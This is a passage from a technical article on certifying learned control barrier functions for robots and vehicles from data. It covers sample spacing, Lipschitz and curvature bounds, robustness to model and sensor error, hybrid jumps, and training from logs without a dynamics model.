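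2. **h is non-negative near the positives.** Within ε of a positive, h(x) ≥ γ_s − L_h ε, which is at least zero if ε ≤ γ_s/L_h.
3. **The derivative condition holds on D.** A point x in D lies within ε of some x_i, where q_i ≥ γ_d. So q_i(x) ≥ γ_d − L_q ε, which is at least zero if ε ≤ γ_d/L_q. The control u_i therefore satisfies the derivative condition at x too.

The certified set C includes only points in D or N. Since h is negative on the shell, C lies inside D and so inside S. C is not empty because it contains the balls around the positives. The derivative condition holds on all of D, which is open and extends beyond C. Any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the condition therefore keeps the machine in C, even if ∇h vanishes somewhere on the boundary.

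### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover states outside D and N. No sample constrains h there, so h could be positive again, even at a collision. A machine that starts in C cannot reach such a region, because its path would have to cross the shell. But a machine switched on there would have no guarantee, even though h is positive. The software therefore has to check that the starting state is in D, as well as the sign of h.

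Starting in D but outside C also does not guarantee that the trajectory stays in D, although Robey and colleagues state that D itself can be made forward invariant. The derivative condition makes h rise from a negative value, but the trajectory can still leave D at a boundary point where h is closer to zero. Staying in D is guaranteed only if every state in D or N where h is at least its starting value lies inside D.

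In their simulations of the ring-shaped example, every path returned to C, including some that began well outside D. They attribute this to the smoothness of h. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one system, and the proof does not cover paths that begin outside D.

### Why the positives need a buffer

If every demonstrated state counted as a positive, steps 1 and 2 would contradict each other on the edge of D. Each point there lies at distance ε from a demonstrated state, so step 2 would make h non-negative, but the point also belongs to the shell, where step 1 makes h negative. No choice of margins avoids this contradiction. Robey and colleagues describe the sign constraints and the shell spacing as possibly incompatible, but with step 2 included the conflict is certain.

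Larger margins seem attractive because they allow coarser samples at a given slope. They also increase the drop from γ_s to −γ_u, which requires either a steeper h or more room. The room comes from the minimum distance described earlier,

b = (γ_s + γ_u)/L_h,

which separates positives from negatives. Where h crosses zero inside this buffer is up to the fit.

If α(h) = κh, multiplying h and all three margins by ten also multiplies L_h and L_q by ten. This doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, so only the ratios of the margins to L_h and L_q matter. Steps 1 and 2 require L_h < γ_u/ε_N and L_h ≤ γ_s/ε. Together these imply b > ε + ε_N, so every positive must be farther than ε + ε_N from every negative.

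A single, roughly straight trajectory cannot meet this requirement at any sampling rate. Its D is a thin tube of radius ε, so every state on the trajectory has a negative within ε + ε_N. No positives remain, and the theorem certifies nothing. The expert has to vary the motion in every direction of the state space, including speed and heading, until some states have other demonstrations on all sides. As described earlier, negatives can still be dropped on a side from which the machine must cross C to reach a failure.

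### The planar example in numbers

In the two-dimensional ring example, each coordinate obeys dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u, and the data contain 80 samples on each of the expert's three circles. Robey and colleagues report a sample spacing of ε = 0.0167 in D and 0.0333 in the shell, and they use α(h) = h.

| Requirement | Margin | Distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h < 0 on the shell | γ_u = 0.3 | 0.0333 | L_h < 9 |
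| h ≥ 0 near the positives | γ_s = 0.1 | 0.0167 | L_h ≤ 6 |
| Derivative condition on D | γ_d = 0.01 | 0.0167 | L_q ≤ 0.6 |
| Drop across the buffer | γ_s + γ_u = 0.4 | 0.167 | L_h ≥ 2.4 |

The slope of h must therefore lie between 2.4 and 6, which is a wide range. Before h is fitted, the theorem guarantees that C contains roughly the ring between radii 0.25 and 0.35. The fitted ring extends from about 0.23 to 0.40 and covers about half the area of D, which extends from about 0.133 to 0.467.

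The limit on L_q is much tighter, at 0.6. Because α(h) = h, the function q_i contains h itself, which falls by 2.4 per unit on average across the buffer. The motion term would have to cancel most of that fall to keep the slope of q_i within the limit. The published check avoids this uniform limit by using each sample's actual value of q_i. It subtracts L_q ε, with a separate L_q for each sample, and tests whether the result is positive. This is a valid use of step 3, and all the samples passed. For example, a sample where the expert moves quickly inward might have q_i = 1, and the check would then allow a slope of 60.

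Balls of radius 0.0167 around the samples leave small holes in the ring. The circles are 0.0333 apart, so a point midway between two of them is already 0.0167 from each. If the point also lies midway between neighbouring samples along the circle, the nearest sample is about 0.021 away. Using ε = 0.021 would close the holes and lower the limits to L_h ≤ 4.8 and L_q ≤ 0.48. The limit on L_h would still be above the 2.4 that the buffer requires of h.

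### Gradients at the samples are not enough

Robey and colleagues obtain the slopes by computing the norms of ∇h and ∇q_i only at the samples. The proof requires a bound over the whole ball around each sample, which the gradient at the centre does not provide.

Consider samples on a line at intervals of 0.0333, with

h(x) = 0.1 cos(2πx/0.0333).

At every sample, h = 0.1 and its gradient is zero, so the check passes with the full margin to spare. Between samples, h falls to −0.1 at the midpoint, and its steepest slope is about 19, more than three times the limit of 6.

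Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the gradient norm at a point never exceeds the steepest slope from that point to any other. In their example, tanh at x = 2, the gradient is 0.07, while the steepest line from that point to another point on the curve has a slope of about 0.58.

Including curvature makes the check valid. If the gradient of h changes by at most L_∇ per unit of distance, then within ε of a sample

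h(x) ≥ h(x_i) − ‖∇h(x_i)‖ε − ½L_∇ε².

At a positive with h = 0.1 and a gradient norm of 2.4, the right side stays non-negative for any L_∇ up to about 430, so a crude bound on the curvature would repair this part of the planar check. For random Fourier features, a formula gives such a bound from the frequencies and the fitted coefficients. The derivative condition needs the same correction for q_i, and that correction involves the third derivatives of h.

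The planar barrier is unlikely to have a hidden dip like the one in the cosine example, because its features have low frequencies and change little over 0.0167. The missing correction leaves a gap in the proof but does not suggest that the barrier is wrong.

A global Lipschitz bound would avoid the problem, but here it is too large to be useful. Robey and colleagues plot h on the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2, and h falls as low as −210. The ring's edge, where h = 0, is at most about 2.4 units from any point in that square, so the slope must exceed 80 somewhere. Any valid global bound is therefore more than ten times the limit of 6. The steep region is far from D and harmless, but only a local bound can exclude it.

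### The cost in samples

Covering a region of width r in d dimensions takes on the order of (r/ε)^d samples. With ε = 0.0167 and r = 1, that is about 60 points per axis.

| State variables | Samples at 60 per axis |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 216,000 |
| 4 | 13 million |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10^10 |

A logger recording ten states a second would need almost 150 years to collect the last number of states, even if it never recorded the same region twice. In six dimensions this grid is slightly too coarse, because the centre of each cell is 0.020 from the nearest grid point. Halving ε multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

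Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth but point out that experts visit only the part of the state space that matters for the task. This reduces r, but it doesn't change the exponent unless the behaviour occupies fewer dimensions than the state. Even then, the buffer needs demonstrations in all the remaining directions. Choosing units for the state variables so that h is about equally steep along each axis avoids wasting samples on variables that hardly affect h.

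The spacing need not be the same everywhere. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use the fact that a state deep inside C can tolerate a larger drop in h. Their system moves in steps from x to x⁺ under a fixed controller. At the samples they check

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)h(x) + γ_d,

and between the samples they prove the weaker condition h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a′)h(x), where a′ lies between a and 1. If h is at least m in some layer of C, the samples in that layer may be as far apart as

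ε = (γ_d + (a′ − a)m) / (L_h(L_F + 1 − a′)),

where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of the controlled motion. With a′ = 1, the result proves only that C is invariant, which is what safety requires. If γ_d = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the allowed spacing at m = 0.1 is ten times the spacing at the boundary. In six dimensions, that part of C needs a millionth as many samples for the same volume. The layer next to the boundary still needs the fine spacing, and in high dimensions much of a region's volume is near its boundary.

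### Bounding the slope of a network

All of these counts assume a known L_h. Computing L_h exactly for a neural barrier is NP-hard, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that the exact local Lipschitz constant is also intractable. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) reviews exact algorithms, whose running time grows exponentially.

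The simplest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a tanh network with weight matrices W₁ to W_k is the product of their norms, ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖, because multiplying by a matrix W stretches distances by at most ‖W‖ and tanh never increases them. This bound can be very loose. Suppose a network has two inputs and two tanh neurons. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the output layer multiplies the neurons by 0.1 and 10. The product of the norms is 100, but the true constant is 1 because no signal passes through both large weights.

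A semidefinite program can account for this. The method, LipSDP, dates from a 2019 paper by Mahyar Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out its mathematics. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δz_j and Δv_j be the resulting differences before and after neuron j's activation. Since the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1,

Δv_j(Δz_j − Δv_j) ≥ 0.

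The program looks for non-negative multipliers t_j and the smallest L² such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 Σ t_j Δv_j(Δz_j − Δv_j)

for all values of the differences, where Δy is the difference between the outputs. The right side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. These multipliers work like the ones in a sum-of-squares proof. In the two-neuron example, the program finds the exact answer, L = 1.

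The original version also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, the feature Robey and colleagues mention when they recommend the method. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites counterexamples to that version and keeps one multiplier per neuron. An engineer who needs a proof should do the same. Solving the program for large networks takes a lot of computation, so *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses explicit solutions of the matrix inequality instead of a general solver.

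These bounds hold for all inputs, and the planar barrier shows why a global constant can be far too large. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) instead bounds every entry of the network's derivative from above and below within a chosen region. Using the ball around each sample as that region gives the local constant needed in steps 1 and 2.

Estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients is faster, but the samples can miss the point where the function is steepest. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that samples that do not cover the whole domain can give only a lower confidence bound on the constant, not an upper bound. This lower bound approaches the true constant as the data grow.

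### Why the gradient's constant is harder

Step 3 needs more than the slope of h, because q_i contains ∇h. If v is the highest speed f + gu_i near the sample and L_F bounds how fast that motion changes with x, the product rule gives

L_q ≤ L_∇v + L_h(L_F + κ)

for α(h) = κh. In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound L_∇ for a neural network except by sampling it after training, which has the weakness just described.

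The difficulty appears even in a network with one hidden layer, h(x) = w·tanh(Wx + b). The slope of h is at most ‖w‖‖W‖. Its second derivative is at most 0.77 · max|w_j| · ‖W‖² in size, since the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size. Doubling W therefore doubles the bound on the slope but quadruples the bound on the second derivative.

For deeper networks, Entesari and colleagues work through the layers one at a time. If a function A takes the output of a function B as its input, the gradient constant of the combination is at most

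L_∇B L_A + L_∇A L_B².

The outer layers' curvature is multiplied by the square of the inner layers' slope, so any looseness in the slope bounds grows quickly with depth. They name the barriers of Robey and colleagues as one possible use of the method. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that an earlier curvature bound also became much too large as networks got deeper. Penalising the bound during training made it much tighter. For barriers, this suggests adding a curvature penalty to the loss instead of measuring L_∇ only after training.

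### Training with a built-in limit

A more direct approach is to build the network so that its slope cannot exceed a chosen limit, whatever weights training produces. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of such networks in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Once the limit is known, a single evaluation of the network can certify a ball around the input. For a barrier, the sign of h is certain within a distance |h(x_i)|/L_h of x_i.

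Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compare three ways to build the layers. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, orthogonal layers use matrices that have norm 1 by construction, and sandwich layers use pairs of matrices that satisfy a joint constraint. Scaling the input and output then sets the limit for the whole network to a chosen value Λ. For the first two designs, the gradient's constant is at most

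L_∇ ≤ Λ^(3/2) · s · k,

where k is the number of hidden layers and s is the largest second derivative of the activation. This bound grows only linearly with depth. In their comparison on randomly initialised networks, the bounds for ordinary networks grew much faster. They also bound the third derivatives, which a complete check of q_i requires.

With Λ = 6 and two hidden layers of tanh neurons, L_∇ is at most about 23. In the planar example, the curvature correction to h is then only 0.003, negligible next to γ_s = 0.1. The derivative condition is stricter. On the expert's circles the speed is at most 0.33 and L_F is about 1.3, so the formula gives L_q ≤ 21. If h is constant along a circle, q_i there equals h, which may be as low as 0.1. Each point then has to be within about 0.005 of a sample instead of 0.0167, which takes 12 times as many samples in two dimensions and over 1,000 times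 as many in six. Using a guaranteed bound on L_q can therefore require far more data than using the slope measured at the samples.

Wei and colleagues study Lyapunov functions, which must decrease as the system approaches a target. Their derivative bounds concern the network itself, so they apply equally to h. They accept some loss of flexibility for faster verification. They also note that rescaling a Lyapunov function can bring its slope below any limit. Rescaling a barrier also shrinks its margins, so a low slope limit does not help unless training also finds a smoother shape.

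*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) tested how the limit affects the certified region, here the set of states from which a controller provably reaches its target. For an inverted pendulum, the largest certified area was 1,511 with an upper limit of 1 and 232 with a limit of 16. The paper attributes the difference to tighter limits producing rounder level sets. The results came from a single random seed. Limits that are too tight can also prevent training or verification from succeeding.

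Other methods do not depend on how closely the samples are spaced. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, training converged within a few epochs on most benchmarks, whereas Fossil often needed many rounds of training and verification, each with up to 1,000 epochs. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) trains the barrier in the ordinary way, then checks it over regions instead of at points.

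## Guarantees under model error, sensor error and jumps

The margin theorem covers the states between samples, but it assumes an exact model of the dynamics and exact state measurements. Lindemann and colleagues extend it to systems with bounded model and sensor errors. Their robust output control barrier function satisfies a stricter derivative condition, which keeps the system safe for every model and state within those bounds.

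### Subtracting the worst model error

Suppose the engineer has a model f̂, ĝ of the true f and g, with

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Δ_F and ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Δ_G.

Under a control u, the true motion differs from the predicted motion by at most Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖. An error in the motion changes dh/dt by at most its own size times ‖∇h‖, and the worst case is an error that points straight down the gradient. The robust condition subtracts this worst loss:

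R(x, u) = ∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) ≥ 0.

If it holds, the true system satisfies the ordinary derivative condition under u, whichever of the permitted models is correct.

The subtracted term can be large compared with the margins used in training. With a gradient norm of 3 and a model error of 0.01, it is 0.03, three times the derivative margin of γ_d = 0.01 in the ring example. The expert's control would then have to achieve 0.04 under the model instead of 0.01. As before, rescaling h does not help, but a flatter h does, within the limit set by the buffer between positives and negatives.

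For the braking car, suppose the real deceleration is within 10% of the commanded one, so Δ_G = 0.1. The barrier h = d − v²/10 has no margin for this error, since full braking at its boundary only holds h constant. With the more cautious barrier h = d − v²/8, full braking at 20 m/s raises h at 5 m/s. The gradient norm is about 5.1 and the loss is 5.1 × 0.5 = 2.55, so R is 2.45 at the boundary.

At 1 m/s, however, the same barrier fails the robust condition. Full braking gives R = −0.27 at the boundary, although even the weakest permitted brakes would make h rise. This happens because the single bound Δ_G allows error in any direction, including error in the equation dd/dt = −v, which holds by definition. Bounding the error in each equation separately avoids this problem. The loss is then a tenth of what braking contributes to dh/dt, and full braking satisfies the condition at every speed.

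This approach guards against the worst permitted error at every state. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally conservative, though less so with a better model. An alternative, input-to-state safety, measures how far errors could push the machine outside its safe set. *Generalizing robust control barrier functions from a controller design perspective* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) develops the robust approach further.

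### Acting on an estimated state

A controller with a camera doesn't have x. It has a measurement y and an estimate x̂ computed from it, with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Δ_X. It can only evaluate R at x̂, so it needs to know how much lower R could be at the true state. If R changes by at most L_R per unit of distance while u stays fixed, the safe condition is

R(x̂, u) − L_R Δ_X ≥ 0.

Lindemann and colleagues prove that if C is closed and bounded, a continuous controller that meets this condition keeps the true state in C, provided it starts there.

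In the car example at 20 m/s, with α(h) = 0.5h and an estimate within 0.25 units of the true state, L_R Δ_X is about 0.6. When the car is exactly on the boundary of C, the estimate may lie just outside it, where R is up to 0.6 lower. The condition then subtracts another 0.6. The two reductions can total about 1.2, which is about half of the 2.45 that remained after the brake error.

During training, each recorded control must satisfy the new condition with margin γ_d at the estimated state. L_R depends on h, which is unknown before training, so the engineer guesses an upper bound on L_R, trains h, and then checks that the bound holds. If the guess is fixed and h is linear in its parameters, the fitting problem stays convex because the new term subtracts a norm of ∇h, which is convex in those parameters.

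Sensor error also affects the spacing of the samples. The theorem now compares measurements instead of states, and the distance from any measurement to the nearest recorded one can be as large as

L_Y(ε + Δ_X),

where L_Y is the most that the measurement can change per unit of state, and Δ_X is now the largest estimation error. The derivative margin must be at least L_q times this distance, with L_q defined over measurements. If the dynamics also vary with time, the margin must cover that variation too, since a finite log cannot sample every moment.

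More data can shrink ε but not Δ_X. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the margin must cover L_q L_Y Δ_X, so beyond some point improving the sensor helps more than adding demonstrations. Larger error bounds can also leave the fitting problem with no solution.

### Where the bounds come from

The proof requires the bounds Δ_F, Δ_G and Δ_X to hold at every state and time at which the controller relies on them, so an average error or the largest error seen so far is not enough. Engineers usually derive f̂ and ĝ from physics or fit their parameters to recorded motion, then compare predictions with further recordings. This comparison can miss errors in conditions that the recordings do not contain, such as ice on the road.

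The proof also assumes that each measurement determines the state. A single image can show where a car is in its lane but not how fast it is moving, while a sequence of images can show both. The assumption fails if two states produce the same measurement, as can happen in dense fog, and no estimator can then tell them apart.

Some systems can estimate the unmeasured part of their state over time. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control Under Uncertainty* combines a barrier with an extended state observer, which estimates the state and the unknown disturbances from the measured outputs.

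The error bound for the estimator is often the weakest of the three. It may come from a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with noisy measurements, or from the errors of a neural network on labelled images. A network can be accurate on every training image and very wrong on a new one with glare or unfamiliar road markings. The safety filter then subtracts too small a margin and may choose a control that is unsafe at the true state. It can't detect the error because its only information about the state is the estimate.

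Lindemann and colleagues cite a method that derives such a bound from finite data, assuming the controls have no limits. The bound holds with high probability, but it does not cover images from conditions unlike those in the data.

### Lane keeping in CARLA

Lindemann and colleagues tested lane keeping with a built-in controller setting the speed and the learned barrier handling the steering. The expert, a PID controller (a standard feedback rule) with access to the exact state, demonstrated a left turn on one course. The steering model was a standard bicycle model, and the speed model was fitted to data. They set Δ_F = Δ_G = 0.1 based on simulations.

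The barrier was a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, trained with α(h) = h, γ_s = γ_u = 0.05 and γ_d = 0.01. With these error bounds, model error alone reduces the margin by at least 0.1‖∇h‖, which is at least γ_d once the gradient norm reaches 0.1.

At each step, the car used the smallest steering command that satisfied the robust condition. It had no separate lane-keeping controller, so the barrier alone had to keep it near its path. For each starting position, Lindemann and colleagues compared the car's largest distance from the path with the expert's.

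The first barrier received the exact state. It was run from 250 starting positions on the training course and 300 on a course that was not in the data. The one collision mentioned earlier happened in one of those 300 runs.

The second barrier used a dashboard camera. An 18-layer image network estimated the distance from the path, but the controller still received the exact speed and heading error, which made the task much easier than driving from images alone. Relative to the expert, the car strayed further from the path than it had with exact state information. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the camera version because the expert still had the exact state.

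Lindemann and colleagues also trained a barrier with Robey and colleagues' original method, which assumes no error in the model or the sensor. They conclude from the plots that the robust barrier did better, but they give no averages or collision counts for either barrier.

These results are evidence about driving performance, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them. Lindemann and colleagues found it hard to satisfy all the theorem's conditions, so they tuned the settings until the car drove satisfactorily. They set the error bound Δ_X to 0.5 based on the network's errors on its training images taken within 2 m of the path. The errors were larger farther from the path, so the bound fails where the car most needs correcting. A larger Δ_X would have covered more of these errors, but training found no feasible barrier with a larger value.

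The guess for L_R was also a tuning choice. In the 2021 version, Lindemann and colleagues used a stated sensor error of Δ_X = 0.1 and a guess of 1 + |u|, so the filter subtracted a margin of 0.1(1 + |u|). In the published version, they used Δ_X = 0.5 and a guess during testing of 0.1(1 + |u|), so the margin halved to 0.05(1 + |u|) even though the stated sensor error was five times larger. They chose the smaller guess because it gave the best results, but did not show that it bounds the true L_R.

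The camera version ran from 200 starting positions, all on the training course, so the experiment does not show how the image network, or the barrier that depends on it, would perform on an unfamiliar road.

### Systems that jump

A walking robot's leg swings smoothly until the foot hits the ground, when the joint speeds change almost instantly. Such a system is called hybrid. The derivative condition cannot guarantee safety at the impact, because h can go from positive to negative without passing through zero.

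Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020), therefore use two conditions. During continuous motion, some allowed control must satisfy the usual derivative condition. At a jump from x to x⁺, some allowed control must give

h(x⁺) ≥ 0.

The second condition has no rate function because it only requires the machine to land in C. Continuous controllers that satisfy both conditions keep the machine in C through any sequence of motions and jumps.

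Their first example is a bouncing ball whose speed must stay at or below 2, so h = 4 − v² is a valid barrier. The ball has two artificial controls. One accelerates it in the air, and the other, u_d, multiplies its speed when it bounces. If the ball hits the floor at 1.9, the nominal controller's u_d = 1.2 sends it up at 2.28, and h drops from 0.39 to about −1.2. At this impact speed, the jump condition allows u_d only up to about 1.05.

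Lindemann, Hu and colleagues trained a neural barrier for the ball on 5,000 safe states and 4,560 negatives. In a 2.25-second simulation, it kept the ball within C in the air and at the bounces, though it was slightly more conservative than the exact barrier. They also checked how many samples met each condition of their sample-based theorem.

| Condition | Samples that met it |
|---|---|
| h ≥ γ_s at the positives | 95.38% |
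| h ≤ −γ_u at the negatives | 96.6% |
| Derivative condition with its margin | 100% |
| Jump condition with its margin | 100% |
| Samples close enough for h ≥ 0 near the positives | 98.81% |
| Samples close enough for h < 0 in the shell | 100% |
| Samples close enough for the derivative and jump conditions | 98.74% |

The theorem applies only if every sample passes, so it does not certify this barrier, even though the system has only two state variables and the data form a dense grid. Failures at the positive samples mainly affect the size of C. The safety proof fails because 3.4% of the negative samples do not meet their margin and 1.26% of samples are too far apart for the derivative and jump conditions. The spacing checks also use the gradient at each sample as the Lipschitz constant, which leaves the gap described in the previous section.

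The second example is the compass-gait walker, a simulated robot with two straight legs that can walk down a gentle slope without motors. Its four state variables are the angle and angular velocity of each leg. The expert applied torque at the hip to keep the walker's energy close to that of its natural gait. The data came from 500 runs of 7.5 seconds each, all with the same starting state for the standing leg but different ones for the swinging leg.

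The safety filter corrected a nominal controller that applied no torque. From one starting state, the walker fell without the filter and kept walking with it. Across many starting states, with eight steps counted as success, the filtered walker succeeded in roughly the same region as the expert, and also from some states where the expert failed. Lindemann, Hu and colleagues suspect that the filter draws the walker back towards C from outside. The walker's ankle motor, which the expert never used, may also have contributed if the filter used it. All these tests kept the standing leg's starting state fixed, so they cover only a two-dimensional slice of the possible starting states.

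*Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) extends the hybrid method to systems with partly unknown dynamics. A model error makes the state after a jump uncertain, so the barrier must stay non-negative at every state where the machine might land. If the floor's return factor could be off by 0.05, u_d can be at most about 1.00, instead of 1.05, for the ball arriving at 1.9.

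These hybrid methods assume that the controller knows the exact state, and the robust output barrier does not cover jumps. Neither guarantee therefore applies to a robot that must estimate from its sensors whether its foot has landed.

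## Learning from logs without a dynamics model

For many robots, engineers have logs of states, controls and next states but no trustworthy equations of motion. The robust barrier does not help, because its error bounds require a model. Without a model, engineers cannot evaluate dh/dt = ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) in the training loss. The safety filter later has the same problem when it must predict how h would respond to controls other than the proposed one.

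In training, the log can partly replace the model. If the machine moved from x to x′ in time Δt, then (h(x′) − h(x))/Δt approximates dh/dt under the recorded control. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* trains its barrier on such pairs of states. The filter, however, must also evaluate controls that were not recorded in that state. If a logged car coasts at 45 m and 20 m/s, the engineer can estimate how fast h falls under coasting, but the filter also requires the effect of braking.

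### Fitting a surrogate model

The direct remedy is to fit a surrogate model to the log. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, and Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, both predict the next state as

x̂′ = x + (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u)Δt,

where f̂ and ĝ are neural networks. Training minimises the one-step loss, which is the average of ‖x′ − x̂′‖² over the logged transitions. The control enters linearly, so the filter's condition stays linear in u and the filter can solve the same small optimisation problem as before.

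The barrier losses for known dynamics then apply with f̂ and ĝ in place of f and g. Tabbara and Sibai add three terms to these losses. The first trains h to make the recorded control violate the derivative condition on transitions that end in an unsafe state, so that the finished filter rejects the controls that led to the recorded failures. The second keeps h smooth by penalising its change between consecutive states. The third is a conservative term that discourages high values of h at states unlike those in the data.

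A surrogate can have a low one-step loss without having learned what the controls do. Suppose every driver in a log brakes at exactly 2.5 m/s². A surrogate with a constant deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and no effect from the brakes predicts every logged transition perfectly. A filter that uses it would let the car coast towards the wall, because the surrogate predicts that the car will slow down without braking. Luppi and colleagues' rank condition would detect this problem for a polynomial model.

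Short time steps also magnify errors. With Δt = 0.01 s, an error of 0.001 in the predicted state becomes an error of 0.1 in the state's estimated rate of change, as large as the model error that Lindemann and colleagues allowed for in their lane-keeping test. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a barrier through an ensemble of learned models and derives a condition for the true system that depends on the model error. With a fixed log, that error can be measured only for the controls that were tried.

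### From images to a latent state

If the log contains camera images o instead of states, the surrogate first needs a state to predict. Tabbara and Sibai train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses each image into a short vector z, called the latent state, and a decoder G reconstructs the image from z. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The surrogate predicts the next latent state ẑ′ from z and u, and the combined loss is

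λ₁‖o − G(E(o))‖² + λ₂‖E(o′) − ẑ′‖² + λ₃‖o′ − G(ẑ′)‖².

The λ₁ term makes z retain enough information to reconstruct the image. The λ₂ term makes the predicted latent state match the encoding of the next image, and the λ₃ term makes the decoded prediction look like that image. Only the λ₁ term updates the autoencoder, so the latent space does not shift while the surrogate learns to predict in it. The barrier is then an ordinary function of z.

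The test task suits this design because a single image shows the robot's whole state. The robot, seen from above, avoids a round obstacle and sets its velocity directly, so its state is just its position. A single image of the braking car would not show its speed, so the encoder would need several consecutive images.

### SABLAS

An earlier method avoids relying on the surrogate's predictions. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, train a barrier and a controller together on a system that they can run but not describe with equations. To improve the controller, training has to know how a change in its output would change h at the next state. The real system returns the next state x′ but no derivative, while a fitted model has a derivative but predicts a slightly wrong state. They combine the two in

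x̄′ = x̂′ + [x′ − x̂′],

and training treats the bracket as a constant. The value of x̄′ is then exactly x′, while its derivative with respect to the control comes from the model.

Suppose a car's brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded deceleration, but the model assumes 100%. At 20 m/s, the model predicts that commanding 4 m/s² of braking for 0.1 s will slow the car to 19.6 m/s, but the car only slows to 19.68 m/s. SABLAS evaluates the loss at 19.68 m/s. It uses the model only to estimate how much braking harder would reduce the loss, and that estimate is too high by a quarter. This makes the training step too large but does not reverse its direction.

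Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone flying among 1,024 others and a simulated ship among 32. They collected a million states during training and 10,000 to 100,000 more to fit the models, compared with ten million for three reinforcement-learning baselines. The safety score, which measures how much of the nominal controller's time in danger the new controller removes, came close to 100%, but a high score does not rule out occasional collisions. Safety got worse when they evaluated the loss at the model's predicted next state instead of the real one.

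SABLAS does not work with a fixed log. The real next state x′ has to result from the action the current controller chooses, so SABLAS runs the system again after each round of training. Qin and colleagues also warn that on real hardware, sensor noise can exceed the difference between two states a short time apart.

### The barrier as a value function

Another way to train without a model is to define h by what the machine can still achieve. Let ℓ(x) measure the distance to failure, with negative values inside the failure set, and let h(x) be the best value of the smallest ℓ along the future trajectory. Since ℓ(x₀) does not depend on any control, it can be split off:

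h(x₀) = max over u₀, u₁, … of min{ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), ℓ(x₂), …}
= min{ℓ(x₀), max over u₀ of h(x₁)}.

Without the indices, this is the recursion

h(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of h(x′)}.

Tayal and colleagues reach the same equation from continuous time, by replacing dh/dt with (h(x′) − h(x))/Δt.

Both properties of a barrier follow from the recursion. Since h never exceeds ℓ, it is negative at every failure, and since h(x) is at most the maximum over u, some control leads to a state where h is no lower than before, so the machine can stay in C. For the braking car with ℓ = d, the best plan is full braking, and h is the familiar d − v²/10.

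For each logged state, training needs only the value of ℓ and the recorded next state. The recursion carries the low values back along the trajectory, so the engineer does not have to decide how many steps before a crash to label unsafe.

### Why the recursion needs a discount

A network can satisfy the recursion exactly by outputting a constant, without learning which states are safe. If ℓ is never below −5 in the log, then h = −5 everywhere is a solution, because the minimum of ℓ(x) and −5 is always −5. This h certifies no states. In a log without failures, the constant could be positive, and h would certify every state.

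The standard remedy is a discount factor β just below 1:

h(x) = (1 − β)ℓ(x) + β min{ℓ(x), max over u of h(x′)}.

A constant can satisfy this only if ℓ itself is constant. Each update also shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at least the factor β, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Wang and colleagues add that the value over an unlimited future may be discontinuous without a discount, and that a discount can fix this.

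With the discount, h gives some weight to the present distance even if a crash is certain, and the discounted solution no longer satisfies the barrier condition, as So and colleagues point out. For the braking car, with β = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to about 35 m, so h certifies a strip of states from which the car cannot stop. With β = 0.999, the error is only about half a metre. The step length matters just as much. If the engineer keeps β = 0.99 but logs the car every 0.01 s, the boundary moves to about 15 m, because the same number of steps covers a tenth of the time.

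So and colleagues deal with this by gradually reducing the discounting to zero during training. Tayal and colleagues list a single value, β = 0.99, and their vehicle experiment uses steps of 0.01 s. The vehicle drives at 0.6 units per second, turns by at most 1 radian per second and has to avoid a disc of radius 0.2. If it is heading straight for the disc, it can avoid a collision only if it is at least 0.53 units from the centre. At 0.48 units the exact discounted solution is still positive, so even a perfect fit would certify some unrecoverable states as safe. It is unclear how many collisions this error causes, because the filter usually starts to steer before the vehicle gets that close.

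### What the logged actions certify

The recursion still contains a maximum over controls, and the log has only one next state for each recorded control. Dropping the maximum gives

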